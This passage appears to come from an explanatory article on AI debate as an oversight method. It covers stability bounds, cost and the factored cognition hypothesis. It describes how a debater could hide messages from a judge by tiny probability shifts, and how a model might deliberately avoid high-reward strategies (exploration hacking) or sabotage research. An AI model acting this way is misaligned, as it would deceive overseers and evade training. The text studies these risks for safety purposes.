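An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. Suppose all 1,000 passages of a contract are fair, but Bob says that exactly one is unfair and that each is equally likely to be the unfair one. If he were right, the contract would be certain to fail, but each passage would have a 99.9% chance of being fair. Alice knows they are all fair, but she can gain only 0.001 whichever passage she picks. The protocol can't reward her much more without also rewarding a dishonest Alice whose contract has one hidden unfair passage.

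The list of 66 papers used to show that most of 99 support an assumption is much more stable. To deny the conclusion, Bob must give some paper at least a 26% chance of being wrongly listed, and an honest Alice can gain 0.26 by picking that paper.

The stability condition uses ρ, the measure of sensitivity in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It requires that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε. The original main theorem of the prover-estimator paper had an error because the paper defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using each sub-claim's own probability.

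The rewards and losses grow by a factor of ρ at each level. If Bob lies about the main question, he must eventually contradict himself or the human judge. Because the stakes grow, an honest Alice then gains more than she has lost so far. Her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every sub-claim. If she is right about only 60% of questions, a suitable Bob can limit her to roughly 60% of that amount. Developers can therefore judge from her average reward whether training has worked.

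The protocol can stop a dishonest Alice without stability. If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it. This makes debate less useful but doesn't cause the protocol to accept false answers.

### How the cost grows with branching and depth

The proven bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims, q. It contains the factor q × 2^(3q), because Bob needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims, 163,840 for five and about 11 billion for ten, so an argument with 66 sub-claims would have to be regrouped into small steps.

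Depth appears in the bound only as d², but it also increases Bob's work indirectly. Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level, so Bob's estimates have to become more precise. Doubling their precision quadruples the work, so Bob's total work grows roughly like ρ²ᵈ, while a full tree has qᵈ claims at the bottom.

Suppose each claim rests on five pieces of evidence, all of them true, and any three would be enough to establish it. Then ρ is 5/3. A tree with ten levels has about 9.8 million claims at the bottom, but developers would need only around 165 debates to get a useful training signal, ignoring constant factors. For Alice to be right on 95% of questions, however, the bound on Bob's work is more than 10¹⁶ operations, even before multiplying by the length of the question, which is far more work than checking all 9.8 million claims.

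By this bound, the protocol saves work only when ρ² is smaller than q and the tree is very deep. A trained model might do much better than the Bob in the proof, but the theorem doesn't show that prover-estimator debate is practical.

### Correct answers can still carry hidden messages

Even optimal play may not stop a debater from influencing the judge on matters outside the question, because several strategies can be equally good at winning. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, can prove that it is unsafe with evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. Her answer is right, but the judge also forms an opinion about the maintenance.

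Holland and colleagues studied this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states how likely people are to give each judgement. She signals one hidden bit, such as whether poor maintenance caused the damage, by shifting every probability slightly up or down. The protocol limits how far small shifts can change the verdict, but the shifts can still carry information.

For a computation with K = 1, the least sensitive case they consider, Alice can shift every probability by almost 0.04 percentage points while changing her chance of winning by no more than about 1.3 percentage points. The information she reveals grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so, ignoring constant factors, about six million steps are enough to reveal a substantial part of the hidden bit.

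As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a run of recent probabilities that all lean the same way. Testing 10,000 steps together can reveal a shift 100 times smaller than testing a single step can. If Alice makes shifts that large, she wins at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time. But the judge has more to check, and Alice could respond with even smaller shifts in a longer debate.

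The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that trained models would do this, and a hidden message might be harmless. But it shows that proving the answers correct doesn't constrain all of the models' behaviour. AISI lists the same concern among its open problems. A model asked for research advice could choose, from many equally good answers, one that makes a later attack easier or contains a hidden message for later use.

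### What would have to replace optimal play?

In 2025, UK AISI sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch replaces the assumption of optimal play with four weaker claims: training has brought the models close to the best strategies for the game, models that play this well give wrong answers at most a small fraction ε of the time, continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising, and errors at this rate can't cause a disaster.

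In the sketch, an AI agent does research in a sealed data centre for about 12 hours, after which developers reset everything. If the agent takes 200 actions and 1% of them are bad, it takes two bad actions on average. That would be acceptable if sabotage needed, say, ten. The argument doesn't cover uses where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

The claim about training is especially hard to support because a model might deliberately avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking). Training could then appear to have finished even though much better play was possible. UK AISI doesn't know how to rule this out, but one idea is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether her reward falls.

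There are also gaps specific to prover-estimator debate, which come from the sketch and from AISI's list of open problems:

- Most real arguments have at least one unstable step. If Alice misreads the question at the start, for example, any amount of good evidence may support the wrong conclusion.
- Bob can give only probabilities, so he can't make counterarguments or cross-examine Alice. She could use a word in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense elsewhere.
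- An honest Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which sub-claim to pursue.
- The theorems are about correct answers. If debate can't settle a question, they don't ensure that Alice gives her honest best guess.

AISI suggests looking for a way to make unstable arguments stable, much as error correction makes computers with unreliable parts reliable. It also hopes that guaranteeing honesty, a weaker property than correctness, would need less stability and computing power. Both are open problems.

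### Do hard questions split into parts that people can judge?

All these schemes assume that a hard question can be split into parts that a weak overseer can judge. Barnes and Christiano call this the factored cognition hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that a large enough HCH tree could work out the answer.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations, people could reproduce the AI's work in steps of their own, and the number of steps would grow only polynomially with the length of the AI's computation.

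Polynomial growth can still be far too much, as the post acknowledges. If the number of steps is squared, a million steps for the AI become a trillion for people. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing out every step. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. Instead of writing out all million, Alice could write her 1,000 and expand only the one Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. This works only if Bob knows which step to dispute, and he doesn't when the argument is obfuscated.

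The thesis is also weaker than what overseers need. People could in principle check every multiplication inside a neural network, but this would confirm only that the network produced a certain answer, not that the answer is true.

The strongest evidence against the assumption comes from human experts. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another won't. That sense is trustworthy because of the physicist's experience rather than a chain of deductions. Language models also learn much of what they know from examples, and a complete justification for what they learned might be as long as their training data.

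The right method may therefore depend on how people or models come to know the answer. The prover-estimator paper suggests that models could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean. One wrong step ruins a proof, but Lean can check every step. Debate would then handle only claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, and such claims are more likely to be stable. Barnes and Christiano doubt that debate will work well for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. They suggest studying when overseers can trust what a model has learned without an argument for each answer.
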